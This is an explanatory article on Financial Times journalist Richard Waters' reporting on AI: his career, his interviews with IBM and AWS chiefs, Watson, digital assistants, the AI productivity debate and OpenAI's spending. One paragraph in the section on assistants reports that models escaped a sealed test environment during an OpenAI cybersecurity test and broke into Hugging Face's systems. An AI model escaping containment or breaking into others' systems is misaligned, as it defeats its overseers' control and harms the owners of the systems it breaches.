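# Richard Waters' Financial Times columns and reporting on AI

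## Who is Richard Waters, and what kind of writing did he do on AI?

Richard Waters is a British journalist who covered the American technology industry for the Financial Times (FT) from San Francisco. He ran the paper's bureau there from 2002 until March 2024, and has since worked as an analyst and columnist. He was in charge of the FT's Silicon Valley reporting when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 and set off the present AI boom. He wrote about AI mostly as a business, examining what companies claimed for it and whether their spending on it made sense.

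### Career

Waters worked in finance and financial journalism before he covered technology. According to the Computer History Museum's *Richard Waters*, he spent two years at Lloyd's Bank International and worked for several financial magazines before he joined the FT in London. His posts there included accountancy and taxation correspondent, securities industry correspondent and editor of international capital markets. In 1992 he shared a British Press Award for the paper's coverage of the fraud scandal at BCCI, an international bank that had collapsed the year before.

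He then spent nine years in the New York office as a Wall Street reporter, as bureau chief and as the FT's first information industries editor, running its technology, telecommunications and media coverage worldwide. If he went straight from there to San Francisco in 2002, he was in New York for the whole of the dotcom boom and crash. He won his best-known prize from the West Coast years, Corporate Finance Reporter of the Year, in 2004 for his coverage of Google's stock market flotation.

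The FT used two titles for his San Francisco job, West Coast editor and San Francisco bureau chief. Roush (2024), in *FT expands its San Francisco operation*, reported on 26 March 2024 that Stephen Morris, the paper's banking editor, was taking over the bureau. Waters moved to a new post, technology writer-at-large, to explore the sector's big trends "through analyses and columns". He was still an FT columnist in December 2025, when he debated AI's economic effects in print with David Rotman of MIT Technology Review. No piece from 2026 has yet been confirmed as his.

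### The terms and the companies

Generative AI produces text, code, images or other content on request. ChatGPT, the most familiar example, is built on a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text until it can continue almost any passage plausibly. Sarah Bird, who runs responsible AI at Microsoft, explained the appeal in an FT interview excerpted by OODA Loop: the technology "speaks human language", so people can use it without learning a computer language.

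A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time, made by a handful of companies at very high cost. That cost largely explains why Waters, a former capital markets editor, found so much to write about. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Companies define it differently, so a prediction that AGI is close means little without knowing whose definition the speaker is using.

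An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks in several steps for a user instead of only answering questions. It might write a program, run it, find the fault and try again. Agents use far more computing than chatbots, which makes them attractive to companies that sell it. Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, told SiliconANGLE (2025) that if generative AI had delivered efficiency gains of 20 per cent, agents could deliver 200 per cent. That is a vendor's forecast, and in much of his work on AI, Waters questioned the basis for such forecasts.

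The companies he wrote about mostly make AI models or supply the computing power for them, and several do both. OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest backer and for years had the exclusive right to offer its models through a cloud service, Azure. Anthropic, which Waters covered as early as 2021, is OpenAI's closest rival. By June 2026 both were planning to list their shares, at valuations that could approach a trillion dollars, according to DW's *Why Anthropic has the edge over OpenAI in IPO race* (2026). Google and Meta, the owner of Facebook, also build models. Nvidia designs most of the chips they all depend on.

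Amazon is involved mainly through Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power and storage. Platformer's *The CEO of AWS on why Amazon is hiring 11,000 interns* put AWS's business at roughly $150 billion a year and described it as Anthropic's primary training partner. IBM, which is older than the other companies, twice astonished the public with AI and then failed to make much of a business from it.

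### How much of the writing is his own opinion

Waters worked in four forms, and a reader who wants to know what he himself thought has to treat them differently.

In his news reports, Waters kept his own view out of sight. He shaped them by choosing whom to quote and in what order, but the judgements belong to the people quoted. One older report covered Watson, the IBM system that won the television quiz *Jeopardy*. Afflictor's *Richard Waters*, a blog's collection of extracts from his articles, includes one critic's verdict from that report on the products IBM was selling under the Watson name: "I'm not aware of a single, super-exciting app." Waters evidently thought this damning line worth printing, but it would be a mistake to attribute the opinion to him.

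Long analyses fall between news reports and signed columns. The writer can weigh the evidence and take a side, but he tends to make the argument through interviews with executives, investors and academics, so readers need some care to separate his conclusion from what his sources say. He argues openly in his own name only in a signed column. After March 2024, Waters' job was solely to write columns and analyses, so his later work is the better guide to his opinions, though he had also written columns alongside his reporting as bureau chief.

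Separately from Waters' columns, the FT publishes editorials under the heading "The FT View", which carry no author's name and give the newspaper's position. QOSHE's *Artificial Intelligence*, a listing of opinion pieces, includes an FT editorial from June 2026 that attacked the White House's "capricious controls on Anthropic", but nothing connects Waters to it.

The last form is the interview, where the opinions are mostly the other person's and readers have to infer the interviewer's from his questions. Two interviews Waters did in 2023 show what readers can learn about his views this way, and how limited it is.

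### The interview with Arvind Krishna

*Arvind Krishna* is an edited transcript of Waters' FT interview with IBM's chief executive in February 2023, about three months after ChatGPT came out. Waters began by asking whether something significant had happened. Krishna called ChatGPT an incredible "marketing moment" and compared it with Netscape, which introduced the public to the web browser but was not itself an eventual winner. He said nobody knew how often such a chatbot would give a completely wrong answer, and that this was tolerable in a consumer's web search but a real problem in a question about someone's bank transaction or medical treatment. IBM sells to businesses, so this was an argument for IBM as well as a fair description of the technology.

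When asked what he told other chief executives to do with AI, Krishna started with customer service, which he thought AI could do better at around half the current cost. He then turned to internal processes such as hiring and promotion, where he estimated that 90 per cent of the work was gathering information, which AI could do before a human made the decision. He concluded that AI would be able to replace clerical white-collar work. He welcomed this because American unemployment stood at 3.4 per cent and there was a shortage of labour. The headline, "If AI can replace labour, it's a good thing", is blunter than Krishna was. He said that tools might replace "some portions of labour" and that this was a good thing "this time". Fortune (2023) was still quoting his remark about clerical work in May, as IBM prepared to launch watsonx, its new AI platform for businesses.

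Waters then said he remembered "very clearly" hearing from technology companies, six or seven years earlier, that they had mastered language and the intelligent assistant. "None of that seemed to pan out," he said, and he asked why anyone should believe this wave would be different. Krishna answered that the earlier systems had worked, but only on narrow tasks. They could check a diary and book an appointment, and at many of IBM's clients they handled about half of all call-centre calls without human help. Unlike those systems, the new models could handle broad and badly worded questions.

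Waters asked what had happened at IBM since its Deep Blue computer beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, in 1997 and Watson won its quiz victory years later. Krishna conceded that IBM had sold Watson as a sealed "black box" when customers wanted components they could build with. He also admitted that it had been "a bit naive" about healthcare, where winning over regulators and acquiring the right expertise would take 15 years, not five. IBM now preferred smaller jobs such as finding and reading documents.

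Waters asked Krishna how far off practical uses of the technology were, as opposed to demonstrations. "I think this is here and now," Krishna said, citing at least a dozen people at a recent gathering in Washington who had asked him about it and were willing to start. Their interest is evidence of demand, but it doesn't show whether the technology produced results.

Waters asked his best question near the end of the part on AI. People had heard for years that technology would improve productivity, he said, "and yet it hasn't shown through in the aggregate data". He didn't want to sound cynical, but he asked why this time should be different. Krishna disputed the premise, saying that economists measure only what they know how to measure, whereas he could see the gains. Designing a chip used to take 600 people and now took about 200, he said, and the big four accounting firms had automated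 at least half the tasks in an audit. He said companies then moved the spare staff into work that brought in revenue.

This doesn't really answer Waters' question, which was about the whole economy. Krishna cited two trades in which the savings were large. His remark about redeployed staff is more interesting, since it would explain why automation hadn't led to mass layoffs. But if those people were producing more, the extra output should show up in the national figures, unless their employers were just taking sales from one another. Waters does not follow up in the printed transcript, and the next question is about China.

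Waters' questions to Krishna show that he had a long memory and thought the burden of proof lay with the industry. They were the questions a sceptical investor would have asked, and they do not show that he expected generative AI to fail. Perhaps his most revealing remark came later, when he gave his own opinion about quantum computers, experimental machines that use quantum physics to attack certain problems. People had begun to speak of a "quantum winter", and Waters took a financial journalist's view, saying he always thought such talk reflected the capital markets: "excitement gets ahead of itself then things retrench."

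### The interview with Adam Selipsky

Five months later Waters interviewed Selipsky, who then ran AWS. *An interview with AWS CEO Adam Selipsky on generative AI* covered subjects including Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and the competition among cloud companies to sell generative AI. Many people in the industry thought Amazon had been caught unprepared. According to the FT's summary under the headline, Selipsky's position was that Microsoft and OpenAI were not far ahead and that there would be choice and competition.

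In answers quoted that week by Runtime, a newsletter on business computing, he said the industry was three steps into a 10-kilometre race and nobody knew whether "the winning companies have even been formed yet". He also argued that rivals were building the wrong thing, because chat interfaces for consumers were "super interesting" but not what a significant enterprise needed. AWS would instead let business customers choose among models from several makers through a service called Bedrock, which was adding models from Anthropic, Cohere and Stability AI that week.

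Runtime's writer found the interview interesting but was tired of the race metaphor, which Selipsky had used for "what felt like the 10th or 11th time this year". Interviews with chief executives often have this weakness, however good the questions, because the executives arrive with prepared lines. The writer did think Selipsky was right about the timing. Microsoft had just disappointed its investors by telling them not to expect a financial impact from its AI investments until the following year.

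Three years later, Selipsky's answers have held up unevenly. His suggestion that the winners might not have been formed yet looks wrong so far, because OpenAI and Anthropic both existed when he spoke and are the two model makers now heading for the stock market at enormous valuations. His answer about customer choice has held up better. In April 2026, just after Microsoft and OpenAI amended their agreement, AWS announced a service for building agents "powered by OpenAI", which Stratechery covered in an interview with the heads of AWS and OpenAI. The choice available to Amazon's cloud customers thus came to include OpenAI, which Selipsky had played down. He had left AWS in 2024, still telling GeekWire in his last days there that generative AI had not caught the company off guard.

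### Who else covered AI at the FT

Waters always shared the FT's AI coverage with other writers, and he was not its lead correspondent on the subject. The work was already divided before ChatGPT, when InPublishing reported on an expansion of the paper's technology coverage. Waters led the team of Silicon Valley reporters, while Madhumita Murgia, the European technology correspondent, covered AI as part of her beat.

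In February 2023, the FT made Madhumita Murgia its first AI editor. Tobitt (2023), in *FT creates AI editor role to lead coverage on new tech*, reported that she would be the lead correspondent on the business, policy and science of AI, answer to the technology desk and share her expertise with other reporters. The announcement, carried in InPublishing's *Financial Times appoints Madhumita Murgia*, said she would work most closely with Waters' San Francisco bureau. In an interview excerpted by Roush (2023), in *How the FT is leading the way by hiring an AI editor*, Murgia described the job as breaking news and explaining how AI technologies work and how they affect business and society. Her beat must have overlapped with that of Waters' team, because the biggest AI companies were in or near San Francisco and were also the biggest technology companies, which his team already covered.

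The reshuffle of March 2024 divided the reporters' beats more clearly. Cristina Criddle, in San Francisco, joined a global AI team under Murgia and took on the West Coast's AI start-ups, as Roush reported. Morris covered Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Microsoft, Camilla Hodgson covered Amazon, and George Hammond covered venture capital, the investment funds that back young companies. Hammond became deputy bureau chief in April 2026 and kept both venture capital and AI, according to Roush (2026), in *FT taps Hammond as West Coast deputy bureau chief*. So an unattributed line from "the FT" on AI could come from any of half a dozen people. For example, Criddle interviewed Microsoft's Sarah Bird about AGI, agents and the risks of generative AI, but one might credit that piece to Waters from memory.

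## Did he think generative AI lived up to its makers' claims?

Waters accepted that generative AI was a real advance, but he mostly thought its products hadn't yet lived up to their makers' claims. He had made the same criticism of AI products well before ChatGPT, above all IBM's. By the end of 2025 he was somewhat more hopeful, though he still couldn't tell how much AI had done for the economy.

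### IBM's Watson

After Watson won *Jeopardy* in 2011, IBM tried to turn it into a business. In *IBM plans artificial intelligence push* (2014), Waters reported that the company was opening a New York base for Watson. Stephen Gold, Watson's head of marketing, said it was already generating "significant revenues", but IBM gave no figures. Oren Etzioni, who ran an AI research effort funded by Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen, was unimpressed and asked, "Would you let Watson be your doctor?" Tim Tuttle, the head of an AI start-up, explained that progress was slow because Watson was a toolkit that a team of experts had to customise for each use, and it needed training on millions of documents for every new field. Gold said that in a year's time customers would need only "weeks or even days" to write an application, instead of months.

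Waters returned to the subject in early January 2016 with a long analysis, "Artificial intelligence: Can Watson save IBM?", in which Etzioni made his complaint about the lack of a single super-exciting app. IBM had begun with what it called moonshots, such as ending cancer and speeding up Africa's development. According to the extract in Afflictor's *IBM’s Initial Plan Was To Apply Watson To Extremely Hard Problems*, Waters wrote that some of these promises disappeared almost at once, and that a broad partnership with Citibank "quickly came to nothing". In 2014 IBM changed course and broke Watson into components that customers could rent separately. Woodside, an Australian energy company, fed in more than 20,000 documents from 30 years of projects so that its engineers could look up details such as the maximum pressure for a particular pipeline. Waters thought this more modest approach was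 starting to produce results for IBM.

At least one reader credited Waters with a stronger opinion than he had expressed. MIT Technology Review's *Don't Blame Watson for IBM's Slide* (2016) praised the FT for questioning whether IBM was using the Watson brand to create a "halo effect" around unremarkable technology. In the longer text reproduced in *IBM Watson*, Waters attributes that charge to critics and includes a response from IBM's head of research, John Kelly, who insisted that everything under the name was "very high-end AI".

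MIT Technology Review cautioned against judging Watson by IBM's financial results. IBM's revenue had fallen for 15 quarters in a row, largely because cloud computing had reduced the need for its servers and mainframes. Even a very successful Watson might not have made up for that decline.

The critics still turned out to be right about the product. In *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson?*, Lohr (2021) reported that Watson had neither transformed industries nor made IBM rich, and that the company had settled on a more modest plan for it. IBM gave up its Watson Health business in 2022, so Krishna conceded very little when he told Waters in 2023 that IBM had been naive about healthcare.

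The best evidence of Waters' own opinion of AI in those years is a column he wrote in 2014 about deep learning. In this technique, which is behind today's language models, a network of artificial neurons sorts data in progressively more refined ways until it can recognise patterns. Waters explained that the idea was decades old and that the computing power of cloud data centres had finally made it useful. He was impressed that Facebook's system could identify faces with 97.35 per cent accuracy. But he warned against equating such results with human intelligence, calling them "parlour tricks, albeit impressive ones" in a passage that Afflictor preserves.

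That now looks too dismissive, since the same family of techniques led to ChatGPT. But Waters also wrote that deep learning might help machines with language and make them far better at interpreting the world around them. He advised working out where to apply the systems' skills and how far to trust them, which most companies are still trying to do.

### The personal assistant that was always coming

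Waters also wrote early on about digital assistants. In discussing Cortana, Microsoft's voice assistant for its phones, he described a race to build "omniscient guides" that would filter the digital world and make choices for their users. He thought a few of them might gain the kind of power that Google had over web search. Cortana could already read a user's email, find a flight and work out when to leave for the airport, but Microsoft made it ask permission first.

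Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were still promising AI assistants in May 2024, when Waters wrote *AI's biggest promise for consumers remains just that*. All three had just held events at which they showed assistants that would anticipate people's needs and agents that would act for them. Microsoft had also announced a range of AI-enabled PCs, which it said would leapfrog Apple's MacBooks. Waters asked when any of this would improve ordinary people's lives. He wrote that people had so far mostly received text boxes that answered questions, help with emails, and summaries, and that it was unclear how much they used them.

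Waters argued that the companies had left two fundamental problems unsolved. One was getting models to respond well to new situations when their training data came from the past. The other was making assistants consistently helpful, which would require them to understand the user's circumstances as well as avoid hallucinations, the confident mistakes these systems make. Google said it had made big strides by enlarging its models' context window, the amount of material a model can take into account at once, but Waters thought there was "a lot still to prove".

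The other problem was making communication with a computer as natural as talking to a person. Waters contrasted Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, who said the goal was close, with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI research, who called it "a very high bar". OpenAI had demonstrated GPT-4o, a model that talked in an informal, conversational style, but Waters warned that the gap between a staged demonstration and an effective product was still large.

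He was soon proved right about that gap. OpenAI's paying subscribers had to wait until September for general access to the new voice mode. Apple was an even better example. Two weeks after the column appeared, the company demonstrated a rebuilt assistant that could draw on what was in a user's phone, but then found it couldn't build the product. In January 2026 it turned to Google's Gemini models to power the assistant.

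Natural conversation has proved the easier of the two problems. In a University of California San Diego study published in March 2025, judges texted a human and an AI system at the same time, then chose which was human. The Week's *The god in the machine* reported that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and a Meta model each passed as human more than half the time. The stiff conversation that Waters and Hassabis had in mind in 2024 is no longer the main obstacle. But this doesn't fully answer Waters, because a program can chat convincingly without knowing what the other person needs done.

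Agents have also made great progress with unfamiliar situations, at least in software. By late 2026 they could often complete programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, adjusting their approach as they met errors. Riemer and Peter (2026) describe one alarming case in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*. OpenAI disclosed in July that, during an internal cybersecurity test, models had escaped a sealed test environment, reached the open internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Systems that can do this can plainly cope with circumstances nobody prepared for them, though whether anyone should trust them with a bank account is a separate question.

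The consumer product has lagged behind. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published a 6,500-word manifesto in which, according to The Week's *Meta*, he said that average people could "soon" have a personal agent working on their behalf. So much of what was promised had still not arrived more than two years after the column. Waters seems to have been right about consumers and too doubtful about the underlying technology. But he gave no date for the breakthrough and wrote that its timing was hard to predict.

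### The exchange with David Rotman

In December 2025 Waters turned from consumers to the whole economy in *The State of AI: Welcome to the economic singularity*, published jointly by the FT and MIT Technology Review. It contains an opening statement by Waters, an answer from Rotman (the magazine's editor at large) and a short reply. Waters and Rotman discussed whether AI would show up in productivity growth, the yearly rise in what an economy produces per hour worked. Waters had raised the same question with Krishna almost three years earlier.

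Waters began by saying that the results had been uneven. Coding assistants had changed the work of software developers, but most companies had seen little benefit. He based the second claim on a widely quoted MIT finding that 95 per cent of generative AI projects had produced no return.

That number is much weaker evidence than it sounds. It comes from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), by Aditya Challapally and colleagues at NANDA, an MIT project that develops infrastructure for AI agents. They reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI initiatives, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior managers at industry conferences. The sample was not random, and the researchers did not audit any accounts. They counted a project as successful only if it went beyond the pilot stage and had a measurable effect on profit or performance, so a tool that saved staff time without a traceable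 effect on either could count as a failure.

Another problem with the 95 per cent figure is that most of the organisations it counts never ran a pilot. Sixty per cent of organisations had evaluated an AI system built for a particular business task, 20 per cent had piloted one and 5 per cent had put one into production. About a quarter of those that ran a pilot therefore got the system into use, which is not obviously a bad rate for new business software. Waters, a former accountancy correspondent, might have been expected to question the denominator. The researchers also found that many people used personal chatbot accounts at work, which would be hard to detect in a company's profits. They recommended agents that learn and remember, which is close to what their own project promotes.

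But he did not conclude from it that AI had failed. He turned to Erik Brynjolfsson, the economist who described a "productivity paradox" in the early 1990s, when companies were buying huge numbers of computers and national productivity figures hardly moved. Brynjolfsson argued that businesses had to reorganise their work before computers made them more productive, and American productivity growth did pick up in the mid-1990s. With AI, Waters wrote, companies again had to organise their data, redesign processes and retrain people. Much of the necessary cloud computing was already in place, which might shorten the delay.

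He also saw some early encouragement in the official statistics. American productivity growth had been stuck between 1 and 1.5 per cent for more than 15 years, and in 2024 it rose above 2 per cent. Over a decade, growth of 1.25 per cent a year raises output per hour by about 13 per cent, while growth of 2 per cent raises it by about 22 per cent. Waters said nobody could tell how long the improvement would last or how much of it came from AI.

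Rotman agreed that productivity was the right test but was less patient. Brynjolfsson expects measured productivity to follow a J-curve. It first stagnates or falls, because companies are spending money and staff time on changes that don't yet produce anything, and then it rises steeply. Rotman pointed out that the computer boom had faded by the mid-2000s. Productivity growth then stayed poor for years, even as smartphones, social media and many apps arrived. A long wait like this could come before a boom, or there could be no boom coming at all.

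Rotman also objected to what the technology companies choose to build. He drew on Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, who thinks the industry pays too little attention to the largest parts of the economy. A factory worker might benefit from photographing a faulty machine and asking an AI for advice, but models trained mostly on the internet are not much help with that. Rotman worried, too, that companies were using AI as a reason for layoffs. He thought lasting gains would come from making nurses, teachers and factory workers more capable.

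Waters replied that they both sounded cautious, and that he would try to end on a positive note. The consulting firm McKinsey thought 60 per cent of existing work was within AI's reach, compared with Acemoglu's 20 per cent, and that AI could raise productivity by up to 3.4 per cent a year. New uses that improved people's jobs would add to that gain.

This is the weakest part of his case, because the two estimates measure different things. McKinsey's figure, from *The economic potential of generative AI* (2023), and the 3.4 per cent both cover generative AI together with other automation technologies. The 3.4 per cent is also the top of a range that starts at 0.5. For generative AI alone, McKinsey's range was 0.1 to 0.6 per cent a year.

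The share of work that AI could affect also explains little of the disagreement. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Acemoglu starts with the 20 per cent of tasks that AI could affect and assumes that companies will find it profitable to automate 23 per cent of those within ten years, or 4.6 per cent of all tasks. He multiplies this by an average cost saving of 14.4 per cent and gets a productivity gain of about 0.66 per cent over the decade. Using McKinsey's 60 per cent instead of 20 raises the gain to only about 2 per cent. To get near the optimists' numbers, one has to believe that companies will automate far more of what is technically possible, that they will save far more by doing it, or that AI will create valuable new work. Acemoglu made his assumptions before agents were much good, so there is a reasonable case for raising them.

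The evidence from 2026 hasn't settled the argument. In February, Brynjolfsson wrote in the FT that the AI productivity take-off was finally visible, and estimated American productivity growth at about 2.7 per cent for 2025. The same month, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues published *Firm Data on AI*, a survey of almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70 per cent of the firms were using AI, yet more than 80 per cent reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The firms expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three.

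Both could be true, because a few very large and productive companies can raise the national total while most firms see no change, and productivity can also rise for reasons unrelated to AI. But the executives' forecast comes to less than half a percentage point a year, well above Acemoglu's figure and far below the one Waters used to try to cheer up Rotman. Waters' more careful statement, that the improvement was real and its cause unknown, still seems about right.

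### Predictions of AGI and superintelligence

Some forecasts are far more optimistic than even McKinsey's. FT中文网's *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?* cites a suggestion by Epoch AI, a research group, that growth could exceed 20 per cent a year under certain conditions. An economy growing that fast would double in less than four years. Such forecasts usually depend on AGI or on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person.

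None of the pieces confirmed as Waters' gives a date for either. He generally attributed large predictions to the people who made them. In a 2014 interview, Google co-founder Larry Page told him that computers and robots would become good at most jobs, that businesses would become ten times more efficient, and that a typical house in Palo Alto ought to cost $50,000 instead of more than $1 million. Page thought cheaper goods would make up for the disruption to people's jobs. Waters let him make his case and called him "a perennial optimist when it comes to technology".

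He was more willing to report evidence against the grander claims. In February 2023 he broke the story of Kellin Pelrine, an American amateur who had beaten a leading program at Go, the board game at which a computer had defeated a human champion in 2016. Researchers had used another program to find a tactic that the Go program failed to recognise as a threat. Pelrine learned the tactic and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Waters that people had been far too hasty in describing machines as superhuman. Waters wrote that most widely used AI systems, including ChatGPT, shared the underlying weakness. Even with this flaw, the Go program could still beat almost anyone who didn't know the tactic.

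Predictions about AGI vary widely. A survey of 2,778 AI researchers, cited by The Week in 2025, put the odds at even that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. In February 2026, an article in Conffab's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) argued that AGI had already arrived. By July, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was saying that "we are now, like, in the singularity", a term for the point at which AI's progress runs beyond human prediction or control. Riemer and Peter replied that he was wrong.

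Since these people are not all talking about the same thing, Waters lost little by not forecasting AGI himself. The term mattered to the business he covered because Microsoft's contract with OpenAI gave it financial consequences. But in the exchange with Rotman, under a headline announcing an "economic singularity", he predicted only that ChatGPT was unlikely to be the last word and that the present boom might prepare the way for advances in fields such as robotics that would do more for the economy.

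## Could the AI companies pay for what they were building?

Waters doubted that OpenAI could pay for its data centres unless its revenue kept growing very fast for years. Its revenue has grown quickly since he wrote that, but in September 2026 OpenAI still expected to spend far more than it would take in over the rest of the decade. The biggest technology companies are much safer because they have other profitable businesses. Much of the argument over whether AI is a bubble depends on which companies people have in mind.

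### OpenAI's missing moat

Waters set out his worries in autumn 2024, in an FT column called *OpenAI feels competitors breathing down its neck*. OpenAI had just raised money at a valuation of $150 billion, and he asked whether people would look back on this as "the peak of generative AI mania". ChatGPT had 250 million weekly users. A small minority of them paid $20 a month, which had lifted the company's annualised revenue (revenue from a recent month or quarter, scaled up to a full year) to $3.6 billion. The valuation was about 42 times that revenue.

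Waters compared OpenAI with Google, which first reached a valuation of $150 billion in 2006. Google's revenue that year was about $10 billion, and OpenAI reportedly expected $11 billion in 2025, so its valuation did not look absurd relative to the next year's sales. But Google already generated plenty of cash in 2006, while OpenAI was on track to burn more than $5 billion in 2024. Waters saw little prospect of this stopping soon, because each larger model cost far more to train than the last, and answering users' questions took so much computing power that costs would rise with ChatGPT's popularity.

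He thought OpenAI's biggest problem was that it had no lasting advantage to keep competitors out. It had cut its prices as its models became more efficient, but rivals' prices had fallen almost in parallel. Google and Meta already had huge audiences and advertising businesses to make money from them. Apple had put ChatGPT on the iPhone, but only to handle questions that Apple's own models couldn't.

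Microsoft joined the funding round even though Nadella had said that large language models were becoming "more of a commodity". Waters noted that the company was also reducing its reliance on OpenAI. About a year later, Runtime's *Microsoft prepares for its post-OpenAI era* covered the company's plan to build its own frontier models. This seems a sensible strategy, since it would let Microsoft profit from OpenAI's success without depending on it.

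The funding round was not the peak, a possibility Waters had allowed for. He wrote that models able to reason through a problem might take over more of the work in business software and draw value away from traditional programs. Coding agents have since done something close to this, and they account for much of the industry's revenue growth in 2026.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI was preparing to take a cut of purchases made through ChatGPT, and it had an agent that could steer people towards a product or even buy it for them. Waters argued in *Google’s AI fight is moving to new ground* that the combination could make OpenAI a power in online commerce, and that Google's hold on advertising was starting to weaken. So far the threat has been small. The research firm Sacra put OpenAI's advertising business at $1 billion of annualised revenue in August 2026, while Google's brings in well over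 $200 billion a year.

### The trillion-dollar column

By September 2025 OpenAI was announcing enormous deals every few days. Waters added them up in *OpenAI is upping the ante massively*. He saw the announcements as a "calculated display of self-confidence", aimed at customers, employees and partners. OpenAI had reasons to look strong, because it was in the middle of a messy corporate reorganisation and its technical lead was shrinking.

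Waters' tally came to about $1 trillion of capital spending, some of it by OpenAI's partners. The largest item was a deal with Nvidia that could support more than $500 billion of data centres. Another $400 billion or so might go on five new sites under Stargate, a project OpenAI had announced at the White House that year. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, and Oracle, a business software company that also rents out computing power, would build them. Waters stressed that the total was a "back of the envelope" figure and that nobody knew how much would get built. The five sites had a three-year timetable, but the Nvidia deal had no end date.

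Nvidia promised to buy up to $100 billion of OpenAI's shares. Even the full amount would cover at most a fifth of the cost of the data centres in the deal. Nvidia would pay the first $10 billion only when the first data centre was operating, which nobody expected before the second half of 2026, so OpenAI needed money from elsewhere to get started.

Nvidia stood to do well out of this. Analysts projected that it would sell an extra $350–400 billion of chips, and Waters noted that it had secured OpenAI's commitment to remain a key customer. He had been following the company's rise since at least 2023, when *How Nvidia created the chip powering the generative AI boom* (Waters and Bradshaw, 2023) described the product behind it. Keeping customers was a concern. *Nvidia tide is lifting the tech sector*, a June 2024 Financial Times column with no byline on the paper's Chinese site, described Nvidia's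 biggest customers as desperate to depend on it less. But when a supplier finances its customer, demand can look stronger than it is, because some of the customer's money came from the supplier.

Waters also asked who would be "on the hook" if demand for AI disappointed. He didn't answer, but the contracts suggest it would be Oracle first. OpenAI was due to pay Oracle $300 billion by 2030, or roughly $60 billion a year in equal instalments. Oracle had to borrow and build before most of that money arrived. If OpenAI couldn't pay, Oracle would be left with the debt and data centres full of ageing chips, and would have to find other tenants. If it couldn't find them, its lenders would be the next to take losses. Waters called Oracle a "relative minnow" among data-centre builders and noted that it already had significant debt.

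The investment firm Blue Owl soon had the same worry. In December 2025 it pulled out of talks to help finance a $10 billion data centre for Oracle and OpenAI. *Data-Center Buildout Goes Big*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cited an FT report that Oracle's growing debt was a concern. Blue Owl still went on financing other Oracle sites for OpenAI.

Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, suggested at a conference that a taxpayer-backed government loan guarantee might be necessary, according to the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on Scaling AI*. She soon retreated from the idea, Runtime reported.

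### Comparing $1 trillion with OpenAI's revenue

Waters' $1 trillion total was about 50 times OpenAI's projected annualised revenue for the end of 2025, about three months after he wrote, though he did not make this comparison himself. AI Central's *Scale vs. Efficiency* gives the projected figure as $20 billion. By July 2026 annualised revenue had reached $40 billion, according to Sacra, so the same total was 25 times revenue.

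The ratio makes OpenAI's position look worse than it was. OpenAI did not have to find $1 trillion itself, because partners would pay for much of the construction and charge OpenAI for using the computers. Those charges must eventually cover the partners' costs, so the arrangement changes the timing and the risk more than the total. The spending would also take years. AI Central reported that in November 2025 Altman put OpenAI's infrastructure commitments at roughly $1.4 trillion over eight years. This averages $175 billion a year, more than four times OpenAI's annualised revenue in July 2026.

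On the other hand, the ratio treats all revenue as if OpenAI could spend it on data centres. Sacra puts OpenAI's gross margin at 33 per cent, so two-thirds of its revenue goes on serving customers. On $40 billion of revenue, that leaves about $13 billion for research, marketing and everything else. This sum isn't directly comparable with the $175 billion, though, because part of the $175 billion will pay for computing that serves customers, and the margin already accounts for such costs.

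Growth matters more than any of this. If OpenAI's revenue doubled every year from its July level, it would pass $175 billion in a little over two years. At 50 per cent a year, that would take more than three and a half years, and if growth stopped, OpenAI could never meet its commitments from sales. By mid-August, according to Sacra, revenue had risen 35 per cent since the start of July, much faster than either rate.

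Waters reached the same conclusion without doing the calculations. He wrote that the whole endeavour would need "significant — and sustained" revenue growth. Most of Stargate's capacity would not be ready until later in the decade, and before then OpenAI had to show that demand still exceeded supply and that customers would pay "serious money".

### More users, but not enough revenue

The FT column *AI upheaval shows little sign of lessening* reviewed the year in late December 2025. It covers Waters' usual subjects, but the version on the FT's Chinese site has neither a byline nor his address, so its judgements may not be his.

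The column described a boom that had benefited the builders of AI far more than its users. ChatGPT's weekly users had risen in a year from 300 million to more than 800 million, but revenue had not taken off in the same way. No new "killer app" had appeared for consumers, and there was no sign of when businesses would start spending heavily. Meanwhile, the price of using a model had collapsed. The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz calculated that $1.10 now bought as much machine intelligence as $65 had two and a half years before. The column said this fitted the tenfold yearly improvement claimed by Andreessen Horowitz, another investor. Tunguz's figures actually imply an improvement of about fivefold a year, which still means a steep fall in the price of the AI companies' main product.

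The boom therefore rested on a few companies with plenty of cash. Eight American technology companies produced about $300 billion of free cash flow (what remains after running costs and capital spending) in the first nine months of 2025, about the same as the year before, even though they spent $100 billion more on capital projects. But the eight included Nvidia and Broadcom, which sell chips to the others, so some of the cash that Microsoft or Google spent remained in the total as Nvidia's. Waters warned in the column that "the stresses could start to show" if spending kept rising at this pace in 2026.

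### Is this boom different from the dotcom years?

The best argument against calling AI a bubble is that its main backers can afford the spending. *The AI spending boom doesn’t (entirely) deserve comparisons to past frenzies* (Hoffman, 2025) made this argument in the same week as Waters' trillion-dollar column. Railway and telecoms companies had borrowed to build their networks, and their failures hurt their lenders too. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon were mostly spending profits from advertising, software and cloud computing. Hoffman wrote that the boom was "being funded, not financed", so a bad bet would hurt shareholders without necessarily setting off a wider crisis.

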